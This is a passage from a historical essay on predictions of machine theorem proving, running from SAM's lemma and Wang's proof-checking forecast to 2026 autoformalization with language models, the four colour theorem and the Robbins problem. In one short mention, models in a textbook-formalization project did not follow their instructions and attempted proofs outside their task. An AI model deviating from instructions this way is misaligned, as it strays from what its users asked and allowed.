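Sometimes a proof has to get more complicated before it gets simpler, so the program also occasionally took steps that added complexity. In one run it started from the axioms of group theory, including e∘y = y and x⁻¹∘x = e. It replaced the e in the first with the longer x⁻¹∘x, which gave (x⁻¹∘x)∘y = y, and then moved the brackets to get x⁻¹∘(x∘y) = y. From this useful formula it went on to prove that x∘x⁻¹ is also e, a standard exercise for students.

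The new result was in lattice theory. A lattice is a collection of objects with two operations, join (a ∨ b) and meet (a ∧ b), which behave rather like the union and intersection of sets. The lattices here have a smallest element 0 and a largest element 1. A complement of a is an element whose join with a is 1 and whose meet with a is 0.

An element of a lattice can have many complements. For example, one lattice consists of a plane, all the straight lines in it through a fixed point, and the point itself. The join of two different lines is the plane, which is 1, and their meet is the point, which is 0, so every line is a complement of every other line. This lattice is modular, which means that if p lies below q, then (p ∨ t) ∧ q = p ∨ (t ∧ q).

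Bumcrot proved in *On Lattice Complements*, a two-page paper that the journal received in January 1964, that if a ∨ b and a ∧ b have complements in a modular lattice, then so do a and b. If r is a complement of a ∨ b and s is a complement of a ∧ b, then x = r ∨ (s ∧ b) is a complement of a, and by symmetry y = r ∨ (s ∧ a) is a complement of b. He left open whether a ∨ b and a ∧ b each have only one complement when a and b each have only one.

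SAM's lemma, that x ∧ y = r, immediately answers Bumcrot's question. If a and b have only one complement each, then x and y must be those complements, whichever r one starts from. Since r = x ∧ y, only one r is possible. The same argument with join and meet exchanged covers a ∧ b.

The lemma itself has a short proof:

1. r lies below y, so by the modular law x ∧ y = r ∨ ((s ∧ b) ∧ y).
2. s ∧ b lies below a ∨ b, so (s ∧ b) ∧ y is the same as (s ∧ b) ∧ ((a ∨ b) ∧ y).
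3. s ∧ a also lies below a ∨ b, so by the modular law (a ∨ b) ∧ y = (s ∧ a) ∨ (r ∧ (a ∨ b)). The second part is 0, because r is a complement of a ∨ b, which leaves s ∧ a.
4. (s ∧ b) ∧ (s ∧ a) is s ∧ (a ∧ b), which is 0 because s is a complement of a ∧ b. So x ∧ y = r ∨ 0 = r.

According to Bennett and colleagues, the mathematician was guiding the program through the elementary theory of modular lattices, partly to see whether it could reach Bumcrot's published theorems, and hoped to attack the open question later. Well before that seemed likely, he noticed that the program, without being asked, had already derived a formula that settled the question. The formula was a crude version of the lemma. The mathematician was presumably Francis Oglesby, since the report credits the resulting theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V".

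The mathematician's and the program's contributions are unusually easy to tell apart. The mathematician, who knew the program's inner workings well, chose the field and steered the program towards it. The program produced the formula and its proof, including key steps that, according to the report, he had not seen himself "despite a reasonable amount of prior effort". But the program could not detect that the formula answered a question someone had asked, so the formula would have gone unnoticed among the other output if he had not been watching.

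The printed proofs are tidier than the original. With hindsight the team could direct the program to the lemma more quickly, for instance by holding back the associative laws until the program had worked out the consequences of the other axioms. James Guard and colleagues published the result in a journal in 1969. By the 1980s the lemma had become an exercise for automatic provers, and Netlib (1988) distributed it in a collection of test problems. Those provers had no mathematician at the screen to help them, but their task was easier because they were told what to prove.

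### Dreyfus and Papert

Dreyfus began his attack on the forecasters before SAM's lemma existed. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and RAND issued his paper in December 1965. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, calls the paper "famously combative". The paper opens with Simon's four predictions and the hope that researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality".

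His main charge was that dramatic early successes in the field kept leading to large claims and then to unexpected difficulties. Gelernter's program was his neatest example. He also cited the Logic Theorist and its successor, the General Problem Solver, and quoted Newell's admission in 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent. He noted with some relish that the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving, Wang's, did not use heuristics.

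Dreyfus also quotes a 1958 passage in which Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the theorem forecast and gave their reasoning. They predicted that reaching the necessary problem-solving power would take "only moderate extrapolation" from what existing programs could do. If they were right, some sign of improvement should have appeared within seven years.

Dreyfus used the missed forecasts as evidence for his argument that people rely on kinds of thinking that no digital computer can reproduce, such as a vague awareness of a whole situation and a sense of what is essential in it. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he still listed the failure to prove any interesting theorem among the signs of trouble.

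Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT who worked on artificial intelligence, wrote the longest reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong and of relying on early work that had been anthologised. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and then lost to one while a paper of his was in press. Papert also denied that the field was stagnating. He compared it to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of his own day worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane by themselves. An outsider who counted the aeroplanes each engineer had built would think progress had stopped.

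Papert's best argument was that Dreyfus ignored differences in computer capacity. Even if a task was beyond the computers of the 1950s, a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might be able to do it. Dreyfus never considered this, and drew conclusions about all possible computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade".

This is a strong reply to the claim that computers can never do such things, but it doesn't defend the forecasts. Simon had promised a theorem within ten years and Gelernter had promised several within three, so their claims were about the machines of the 1960s. On that narrower question, Dreyfus was right. Papert also wrote that it would be easier to accuse Simon of publicly underestimating what the field had done and could do. That was an odd claim to make in January 1968, two months after Simon's ten years had ended without a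 computer becoming chess champion.

### 14 November 1967

SAM's lemma was in existence by the time the ten years ended, since the report that describes it covers work up to 30 September 1966. Here is how it measures up to the printed forecast, word by word:

| Simon and Newell's words | SAM's lemma |
|---|---|
| within ten years | yes, with more than a year to spare |
| a digital computer | a computer and a mathematician together |
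| will discover | the program derived the formula unprompted, but the mathematician recognised what it was |
| and prove | yes, though the mathematician chose the starting formulas |
| an important | no |
| new mathematical theorem | yes, it settled a published open question |

Whether the lemma fulfilled Gelernter's forecast depends on whether it was important. Bennett and colleagues called it "an important result", but they had built the program and were excited chiefly by the lemma's implications for their method. Elsewhere they described it as a "rudimentary demonstration" of what people and machines could do together, and proving theorems "of real mathematical substance" was still their goal. Bumcrot's question came from a two-page paper and had been in circulation for about two years. There is no sign that specialists had struggled with it, and the answer takes four lines.

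On a strict reading, the forecast had failed by 1967. No computer had discovered an important theorem, and the one that had helped to find a minor theorem needed a person to steer it and notice the result. A generous reader could count this joint work as the computer's, and could even say that the program met the hardest requirement, discovery, better than many later provers did, because no person had written the lemma down first. Even then, the theorem was not important, as the forecast required.

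Without that word, which Boehm left out of his *Fortune* article, the forecast came true by 1966. SAM's lemma would also have been Simon's best candidate in 1994, when he claimed that a computer had proved a significant theorem on time, but the lemma is new, not significant.

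## Wang's forecast that machines would check proofs before finding new ones

In the conclusions of *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Hao Wang wrote that machines might help research mathematicians sooner "not by proving new theorems, but by formalizing and checking outlines of proofs". Simon, Newell and Gelernter expected computers to be useful in mathematics for the more ambitious task of finding proofs.

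From the start, Wang had wanted to give a machine ordinary textbooks as outlines and have it fill in the gaps in every proof, and he regarded his programs for the logic in *Principia* as preparation. His list had Edmund Landau's book on the number system, G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright's on number theory, Hardy's on calculus, Oswald Veblen and John Young's on projective geometry, and the many volumes of Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory. Wang also imagined machines expanding abstracts into papers and papers into textbooks, and checking new results much as a programmer debugs a program.

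Wang made two bolder forecasts in the same paper. He thought his approach could lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". He also thought formalization promised to let machines do "a major portion of the work" that took up research mathematicians' time. He gave no dates, though he also described the projects in his conclusions, including the textbooks, as not too remote.

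Wang expected checking to come first because he thought it much easier for a machine to fill in a known proof than to find a new one. In the earlier example of a twenty-line proof with ten choices for each line, a textbook that supplies every fifth line replaces one search of 10²⁰ candidates with four separate searches of 10⁵ each. A machine that tries a million candidates a second would get through all 400,000 in less than half a second.

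### Landau's textbook in Automath

Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* was the first book on the list to be entered into a computer. In early 1967 N. G. de Bruijn, a mathematician in Eindhoven, conceived Automath, a family of formal languages whose texts a computer can check. A year later his group decided to test it on a complete book. They chose Landau's because it is detailed, evenly written and presupposes no other mathematics. The book starts from axioms for the whole numbers and constructs the fractions, the real numbers and the complex numbers.

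L. S. van Benthem Jutting did the translation, finishing it and the machine check in September 1975. His thesis on the work, *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* (1977), came out as a book in 1979.

Each line of an Automath text introduces a name and states its type, meaning the kind of thing it stands for. A line might define 2 as the successor of 1 and state that its type is "natural number". Automath treats statements as types too. An object of the type "x = y" is a proof that x = y, so proving a theorem means defining an object whose type is that theorem. The checker works out the type of each definition from the earlier lines and rejects the definition if that type doesn't match the stated one.

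Landau's first theorem is that if x ≠ y, then x′ ≠ y′, where x′ is the number after x. His proof is one sentence: otherwise x′ = y′, and so x = y by axiom 4. In Automath it becomes four lines:

| Name | Definition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| N | an assumption | x ≠ y |
| I | an assumption | x′ = y′ |
| T1 | axiom 4, applied to x, y and I | x = y |
| Satz 1 | a theorem of logic, applied to N and to the step from I to T1 | x′ ≠ y′ |

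The last line uses the theorem of logic that if A implies B and B is false, then A is false. The checker accepts T1 because axiom 4 turns any proof of x′ = y′ into a proof of x = y. If van Benthem Jutting had written "y = x" as T1's type, the checker would have rejected the line, because nothing in it reverses the equation.

De Bruijn's group had claimed that formal text need not keep getting longer relative to ordinary text as the mathematics becomes more advanced. Van Benthem Jutting tested this by counting the formal expressions for each German word in Landau's *Grundlagen*. He found 3.8 in the first chapter, which has no calculations, 6.4 in the fourth, which has complicated definitions by cases, and 5.5 in the last. This is decent evidence for the claim, although one elementary book can't show what happens in research mathematics. Landau's book has about 30,000 words, and *A translation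 of Landau's "Grundlagen" in AUTOMATH* (1976) has 491 pages. One version of the checking program checked the whole translation in about 80 minutes.

Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, calls the translation a landmark. Wang had in mind a machine that would fill the gaps in textbook proofs, but van Benthem Jutting did this himself for Landau's proofs, and the computer only checked the result. The Automath group chose this division of work because they reasoned that many mathematical theories have no decision procedure, so people have to supply the proofs along with the theorems. Wang had answered this argument in 1960 by pointing out that expanding a sketch into a full proof is decidable in theory. He was right, but this was little help in writing a program that could do it for a whole textbook.

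The translation also shows why Wang's success with *Principia* was a poor guide to the rest of his plan. He had tackled logic first because everything else depends on it. Logic takes up only about 4% of the expressions in van Benthem Jutting's text, and van Benthem Jutting concluded that formalizing logic is much easier than formalizing mathematics itself.

The project ended in the mid-1970s. According to the *aut 4.1 manual*, it produced only one other large text, on real analysis, which nobody ever entered into a computer.

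### The price of a textbook

In 2002 Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, estimated the work needed to formalize everything that working mathematicians take for granted. In *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, he equated this with the undergraduate curriculum, which in the Netherlands had twelve subjects, and counted one 400-page textbook per subject.

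He compared the file size of formal texts with that of the ordinary texts they came from and called the ratio the de Bruijn factor. It was close to 4 in every system he examined. Two large projects, one in Nijmegen and one using the Polish proof checker Mizar, suggested that a megabyte of formal text takes about two and a half years of one person's work. At 3 kilobytes a page, the whole library comes to:

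12 textbooks × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes × 4 × 2.5 person-years ÷ 1,024 kilobytes ≈ 140 person-years

That is about 12 person-years for each textbook. If the books by Hardy and Wright, Hardy, and Veblen and Young are typical, those three items on Wang's list would have taken about 36 person-years in total, not counting Bourbaki.

Some lines take far more work than this average. The Jordan curve theorem states that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. A textbook may give it only a few lines because it seems obvious. Mizar's users had been formalizing it since 1992, and Wiedijk estimated that they had spent four person-years on it without finishing.

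### The QED Manifesto

Wang's hope reappeared on a larger scale in *The QED Manifesto* (1994), an anonymous proposal to put "all important mathematical knowledge and techniques" into one computer system and have a simple program check every proof. The proposal's nine reasons ranged from making aircraft reliable to building a monument against cultural relativism.

The QED Manifesto set no deadline, but it made some claims that we can check. It said that experts could already formalize mathematics in at most ten times as long as a skilled mathematician takes to write a textbook proof, and often much faster. It also said that a tenth of one percent of mathematicians would probably be enough to build the system, and that if people had started cooperating 25 years earlier, the system could already have contained all of undergraduate mathematics. Counting 25 years forward from 1994 implies a date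 of 2019.

The claim about effort is fairly accurate. If a mathematician spends one or two years writing a textbook, Wiedijk's 12 person-years is six to twelve times as long. The harder problem was finding people to do the work. The manifesto had raised the question of why a researcher should risk a career on a small part of a vast undertaking, but gave no good answer. According to nLab's *The QED Project*, the project seems to have died out around 1996.

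Wiedijk's *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007) gave two main reasons why the plan had stalled. Very few people worked on formalization, because a finished formal proof had no immediate further use and established a theorem that mathematicians already believed. Formal proofs also looked like program code, which most mathematicians don't enjoy reading.

The systems also had technical limits. Wiedijk chose four statements, from calculus, algebra, category theory and set theory, that most mathematicians would find unproblematic, and argued that none of the leading proof checkers could express all four well. Even so, people had formalized 77 of the 100 well-known theorems on a list he kept, 63 of them in HOL Light, the most successful system.

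Wiedijk still expected the QED system to arrive, and sooner than people thought. He reported that his colleague Henk Barendregt liked to ask others when it would come. Their answers ranged from "it already is here!" to about fifty years, and those with the most experience of formalization were the most pessimistic.

### Two long proofs and a shared library

A few teams found a result worth the trouble. After Georges Gonthier checked the proof of the four colour theorem, he led a team of about fifteen people who formalized the odd order theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. They finished in 2012, after six years. The work took at most 90 person-years, and surely far fewer, since 90 would require everyone to have worked on nothing else throughout.

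Thomas Hales had a more pressing reason to want a check, because referees could not fully certify the proof of the Kepler conjecture he had announced in 1998, which relied on long computer calculations. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Hales started a project to formalize the proof in 2003, estimating that it would take about 20 person-years, and completed it with a large team in 2014. This is the best early case for Wang's view that machine checking would be of practical use, because it settled a doubt that human referees could not.

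Most mathematicians had no such problem and carried on without proof checkers. The library changed first. Lean, a proof checker first described in 2015, has a shared library called mathlib, and many mathematicians contribute to it. Wiedijk had written that he would believe in a well-organised library with many contributors when he saw one, and mathlib comes close. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 2.2 million lines in March 2026. By then, seven years after the manifesto's implied date, it covered much but not all of undergraduate mathematics, along with selected graduate topics.

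Mathlib's growth had also become roughly linear after an early acceleration. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that mathematicians would need 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks in the library before they could routinely formalize new research. Their formalization of one textbook has 130,000 lines. At that length, 1,000 textbooks would be about 60 times as long as all of mathlib.

### Machines that fill in the gaps

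The plan Wang described, for machines to write the formal proofs, began to work for whole textbooks in the winter of 2025–26. In November 2025 Josef Urban, who had studied automatic formalization since 2014, gave language models the 241 pages of general topology in a textbook by James Munkres. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a simple method. A model writes some formal text, a proof checker called Megalodon reports the errors, and the model tries again. Whenever the model stopped, a script sent it the same short instruction to continue, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

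By 4 January 2026 the project had produced 160,000 lines, most of them in those two weeks, for about $100 in subscription fees. The models needed supervision because they sometimes formalized a special case where the book had a general definition, and they once discarded 9,000 lines of finished work. In 2014 Urban had estimated that usable automatic formalization was 25 years away, in 2039. He called the estimate conservative, and it was about 13 years too pessimistic.

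Urban's version did not yet cover the whole text. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a complete version in another proof checker, Isabelle. It covers all 39 sections with no missing proofs and took 24 active days.

Gloeckle and colleagues used many copies of Claude 4.5 Opus at once to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of about 500 pages. Some copies translated definitions and theorems, others wrote the proofs, and others reviewed the results before they went into the shared files. After a week and about 30,000 runs, the system had formalized all 340 target definitions and theorems.

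At Wiedijk's rate, a book of this length would take 15 person-years to formalize. The week of computing cost about $100,000, which Gloeckle and colleagues think is no more than a team of experts would have charged. If they are right, human formalizers must also have become much faster since 2002, perhaps because they can now build on a large library.

In *Paper2Lean* (November 2026), Bai, Li and colleagues extended the approach to research papers. Their system turned each of 20 papers on mathematical optimization, 411 pages in all, into a set of Lean files that the checker accepted. They also mention a complete Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in 2026.

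The machines have made formal text much cheaper to write, but no shorter:

| Formalization | Pages of source text | Lines of formal text | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, Urban (incomplete) | 241 | 160,000 | 660 |
| Topology, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* | 241 | 85,472 | 350 |
| Combinatorics, Gloeckle and colleagues | 500 | 130,000 | 260 |
| Optimization papers, Bai and colleagues | 411 | 110,910 | 270 |
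| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions, by the company Math, Inc. | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 |

If a printed page has about forty lines, the combinatorics book needed six or seven lines of Lean for each line of print. That is no improvement on Wiedijk's factor of 4, though line counts and file sizes aren't strictly comparable. The sphere-packing figure reported by Gloeckle and colleagues is much higher, probably because research articles rely on many earlier results that the library does not yet contain. Bai and colleagues avoided much of this extra work by building a library of background results before they started on the papers.

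### What a proof checker cannot check

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the book says. *The QED Manifesto* warned in 1994 that no mechanical method can guarantee this. People who wrote formal text by hand presumably understood the theorem they were translating, but when a machine does the translation, someone has to compare the two versions afterwards.

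Four experts checked the 494 translated items for Bai and colleagues and judged 473 of them, or 95.7%, faithful to the papers. Lean had accepted all 494. In one kind of mistake, the system added an assumption that the paper does not make, which can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. The 21 errors fell in seven of the 20 papers, and a reader who relied on one of those statements would have a valid proof of a different theorem from the one in the paper.

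*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system translating a logic textbook that has the same rule for "for all" as Wang's Program III, in which a new name replaces x. The system's first version of the rule left out the condition that the name must be new. Lean accepted this as a definition, although it allowed false conclusions, for instance "everyone is bald" from "Socrates is bald". A later review compares the formal version with the textbook to catch such mistakes.

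Wrong definitions can go unnoticed for a long time because some theorems still hold for them. In the combinatorics project, the system defined one complicated operation twice, and each definition was wrong in a different way. The models proved whatever happened to hold for the wrong versions. When a lemma turned out to be false, they recorded a counterexample but did not trace the problem back to the definition.

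Machine checking has also started to find people's mistakes, as Wang hoped when he compared it to debugging. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers and exposed a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

### The rest of Wang's list

Landau's book is the only one of the five items that clearly counts as done, and a person did it. The others have fared as follows:

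| Item | What people have formalized |
|---|---|
| Hardy and Wright, number theory | Important theorems, including quadratic reciprocity, Wilson's theorem and Fermat's little theorem, all by 1994; apparently not the whole book |
| Hardy, calculus | Standard results such as Rolle's theorem, also by 1994; apparently not the whole book |
| Veblen and Young, projective geometry | Apparently no complete version |
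| Bourbaki | No complete version of the series |

This makes the record look worse than it is, because people who formalize calculus or topology today have newer textbooks to choose from. Terence Tao has begun a Lean version of his own *Analysis I*, according to *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), and Munkres covers much of the same material as Bourbaki's volumes on topology. The combinatorics project cost about $200 a page, so a 400-page textbook would cost about $80,000. The systems of 2026 could probably formalize the remaining textbooks on Wang's list.

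### Order, date and method

Whether Wang got the order right depends on who does the formalizing. If a person writes the formal proof, checking came first, since van Benthem Jutting finished formalizing Landau's book in 1975 and EQP solved the Robbins problem in 1996. But Wang wanted the machine to fill in the gaps in the proofs, and machines could not do that for a whole textbook until about thirty years after the Robbins proof. By then they were also proving new theorems. Bai and colleagues note that AI systems made notable progress on open conjectures in 2026, the same year as most of the formalizations described here.

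Wang's reason for expecting this order held up better than his forecast. The models in the combinatorics project sometimes did not follow their instructions and tried to prove theorems that the textbook only cites. Gloeckle and colleagues found that proving these was often considerably harder than translating a proof from the book. Formalizing a known proof is easier for a machine than finding one, as Wang supposed, but it required a machine that could read a textbook, and none existed until language models had also become good at finding proofs.

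Wang was far too optimistic about the date. Machines began to formalize whole textbooks 66 years after his paper, which is remote by any ordinary standard, and he had died in 1995. His forecast about "a major portion" of mathematicians' work had no date, so it cannot have failed. Formalization alone had not fulfilled it by March 2026, when Gloeckle and colleagues still described refereeing as largely manual.

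Wang expected the method to come from mathematical logic. He wanted to extend proof procedures like his own with strategies for each subject, such as trying the whole conclusion first when a proof in number theory needs induction. He doubted that a machine could fully imitate a mathematician in advanced work. The systems that eventually formalized textbooks had learned from human writing, and Gloeckle and colleagues organized theirs like a team of human programmers.

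Logic still supplies the checker, without which nobody could trust 130,000 lines of machine-written proof. Wang's more general idea of "buying originality with plodding" also describes Urban's repeated instruction rather well. The evidence is mixed for automatic provers of the kind that logicians developed in the 1960s. Urban tried passing steps to a modern one and found it not very useful so far, but the Isabelle project heavily used Sledgehammer, a tool that sends unproved steps to several such provers at once.

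## The four colour theorem, the Leibniz Prize and the Robbins problem

In the summer of 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois finished a proof of the four colour theorem that had taken about 1,200 hours of computing. The problem dated from 1852 and was one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof came more than eight years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Unlike SAM's lemma, the theorem was indisputably important, but there was doubt about how much of the proof was the computer's work.

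### The smallest counterexample

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries.

We can assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner, since other maps are easy to adapt. We give each country a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours, counting the sea around the map as a country. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, borders and countries, implies that the scores always add up to 12. Each of the six faces of a cube, for example, has four neighbours and scores 2, which gives a total of 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country must have a positive score, and therefore five neighbours or fewer.

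If a country has three neighbours, the map cannot be the smallest counterexample. Without that country the map is smaller, so it can be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a fourth for the country when it is put back.

A country's four neighbours may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English lawyer and mathematician, found a way to free one of the colours. He followed every path from the red neighbour that goes only through red and blue countries. If no such path reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue in all the countries visited turns the red neighbour blue, so the country in the middle can be red. If a path does reach the blue neighbour, it cuts off the green neighbour from the yellow one, so the same swap with green and yellow will work.

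Kempe thought he could handle five neighbours with two swaps. Eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that the first swap can spoil the second. According to *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024), mathematicians then tried to repair the proof by replacing the single five-sided country with larger groups of countries, called configurations.

The repair is to find an unavoidable set of reducible configurations. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that might be the smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if any colouring of the countries around it extends to the countries inside, possibly after some of Kempe's swaps. Such a set proves the theorem because the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of its configurations, but it cannot contain a reducible one. If it did, we could remove the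 countries inside, colour the smaller map that remains and extend that colouring to the whole map.

The scores can show that a set is unavoidable. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that if every country has at least five neighbours, then some country with five neighbours borders another that has five or six. If this were false, each country with five neighbours could give a fifth of a point to each of them, which would reduce its score from 1 to 0. Countries with six neighbours have 0 and receive nothing. A country with seven starts with −1. At most three of its neighbours can have five neighbours themselves, because no two such countries may touch, so it ends with at most −2/5. Larger countries end with even lower scores. No country now has a positive score, but the total is still 12, which is impossible.

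Kempe's swaps cannot show that two adjacent five-sided countries are reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff found the first reducible configuration that went beyond Kempe's, a diamond of four five-sided countries. The difficulty was finding enough reducible configurations to make an unavoidable set.

### Fifteen hundred configurations

Testing a configuration is a routine matter of listing every colouring of the ring of countries around it and checking whether each extends to the inside. The ring around Birkhoff's diamond has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings, few enough for a person to check by hand. A ring of 14, the largest that Appel and Haken allowed, has 199,291.

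Appel and Haken built on the work of Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who had developed the method of moving scores between countries. They adjusted the method's rules until they had an unavoidable set in which every configuration passed the computer's test. Colton puts the number of configurations at around 1,500, so each took an average of 48 minutes of computing.

Other accounts give different totals. Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* gives 1,476, and Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) gives 1,834. Appel and Haken removed redundant configurations from their list over time, which probably explains the difference.

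Cook stresses that the mainframe "simply executed" the program that Appel, Haken and the programmer John Koch had given it, and did not generate the proof. Cook suspects that Koch deserves more credit than he received. Beeson likewise says the theorem did not fulfil Simon's prediction, because mathematicians had already reduced the problem to a set of cases and the computer only checked them.

The four colour theorem was an important new theorem proved with a computer's help, which is less than Simon and Newell had predicted. If a proof is a list of lines, each following from earlier ones, then the computer worked through nearly all the lines of this one, and no person could have done so. But the computer had very little to find. People had designed the test for a configuration, which always ends with a yes or a no, like a truth table, and had decided what to do with the answers.

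### The check in Coq

The computer's part in the proof caused a stir in 1976. According to Beeson, the journal's editors asked for an independent program to check the result. SciLogs' *Automatizing proofs from Aristotle to the 21st century* defends the mathematicians' suspicion of large programs written for a single proof. Few people ever run such a program, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for years.

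In 1996 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, but they still needed a computer to check them. Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, formalized this version in 2005 with the proof checker Coq. He used Coq both to write the program that checks configurations and to prove that any configuration the program accepts is reducible. Readers then had to trust only Coq, which many people had used for other proofs, rather than a special-purpose program.

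The formal check ended any serious doubt that the theorem was true, but it didn't make the reason any clearer. Cook writes that there is still no satisfying proof, one that lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

Half a century later, mathematicians still use the same plan. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a new proof with 8,202 configurations, which computers again had to check. The list is longer partly because the proof also yields a fast method for colouring large maps, which works by finding many reducible configurations at once. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) credits this work with important new insights into graphs.

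The new paper also deals with the possibility, not explicitly addressed in earlier published proofs, that two countries in a configuration might share a border the configuration doesn't show. A computer check confirmed that this causes no trouble for the 8,202 configurations or for the 633 from 1996.

### A prize for a substantial theorem

In 1980 the foundation of Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, offered $100,000 to the makers of the first computer to beat the world chess champion. A few years later it offered the same sum for a major mathematical discovery by a computer. Amarel (1984) passed on the news to an internet discussion group in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*. Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas would lead a committee to write the rules. Most of its eleven other members were mathematicians, including Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein. Bledsoe hoped that the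 prize would "stimulate the use of computers in mathematical research".

Any such committee had to say what would count as important, which Simon had not done in 1957. The American Mathematical Society (AMS), which took over the awards in the mid-1980s, gives the criteria in *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*. The main award, the Leibniz Prize, was for a "substantial" theorem whose proof owed a great deal to a computer. The result had to be good enough to compete for an established AMS prize or even a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of classical theorems, such as the fundamental theorem of algebra, were when they first appeared. That theorem states that every polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers.

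The program had to be more than a "mere auxiliary". It could qualify by contributing new techniques, original definitions or interesting intermediate results, among other things.

These criteria are much clearer than Simon and Newell's one word, "important", because they judge the machine's theorem by the standard mathematicians already apply to each other's work. They are also more lenient in that they don't require the computer to formulate the theorem.

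The four colour theorem was proved too early for the prize, but it shows how the criteria would work. It would easily have met the criterion of importance, since Appel and Haken won the Fulkerson Prize, which the AMS helps to award, for it in 1979. It would probably have failed on the computer's role, because the computer checked cases following a plan devised by people, which is clearly auxiliary work.

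The foundation also paid for two smaller prizes:

| Prize | Purpose | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz | a substantial theorem | none |
| Milestone | foundational work on automatic proof | Hao Wang (1983), J. Alan Robinson (1984), Woody Bledsoe (1991) |
| Current | promising research in progress | Larry Wos and Steve Winker (1983), Robert Boyer and J Moore (1991) |

The foundation eventually withdrew its support, and the AMS had no plans for further awards. Fredkin's chess prize, however, was won. *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces a news report from July 1997 in which the three builders of Deep Blue collect their $100,000. Anyone could see that Kasparov had lost, whereas the Leibniz Prize had a vaguer criterion and needed a committee to decide whether a theorem was good enough. Nobody won the Leibniz Prize mainly because no computer result of the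 1980s or 1990s came close to the standard.

Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University helped announce the mathematics prize in 1984. In a 2019 talk, he still listed the discovery of a major mathematical result by AI among the field's unfinished challenges.

In 2026 the AMS revived one of the prizes with a different aim. According to the AMS's *Milestone Prize for Foundational Work in Formal Verification* (2026), the award is now $5,000 a year for work published within the previous six years that will help future formalization projects. The trading firm XTX Markets finances the fund that provides the money. Riehl (2026), in *Milestone Prize in Formal Verification*, describes the prize as "newly created/resurrected". It rewards proof checking, which Wang had expected to become useful first. It goes to the people who did the work, and does not require a computer to discover anything.

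### Three equations

Wos and Winker, the first winners of the Current Prize, worked on automatic provers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. One of their problems was about Boolean algebra, the laws that "and", "or" and "not" obey. In 1933 the Harvard mathematician Edward Huntington showed that all these laws follow from three equations. The first two allow us to reorder the terms of an "or" statement and to move its brackets. If we write + for "or" and n for "not", the third is:

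- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins suggested replacing the last equation with one that has one n fewer:

- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This equation is true in ordinary logic, where "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is equivalent to x because y cannot be both false and true. Every Boolean algebra therefore satisfies Robbins's equations. The Robbins problem is whether the converse holds, so that everything that satisfies Robbins's equations is a Boolean algebra. To prove that it does, it is enough to derive Huntington's equation from them. The two equations are easy to confuse, and Colton's survey prints Huntington's as Robbins's.

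Neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof or a counterexample. The logician Alfred Tarski liked the problem and gave it to many students and colleagues, who also failed to solve it. William McCune, who eventually solved it with his program, notes in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robbins equation* that every finite system obeying Robbins's equations is Boolean. Any counterexample would therefore have had to be infinite, so a computer could not find one by trying small cases.

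### Winker's conditions

Winker heard of the problem in 1979, and Wos suggested that he look for extra assumptions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Some were easy to find. It is enough, for example, that n(n(x)) = x for every x, or that there is an element 0 with x + 0 = x for every x. In the early 1980s Winker found two much weaker conditions:

- there are some c and d with c + d = c
- there are some c and d with n(c + d) = n(c)

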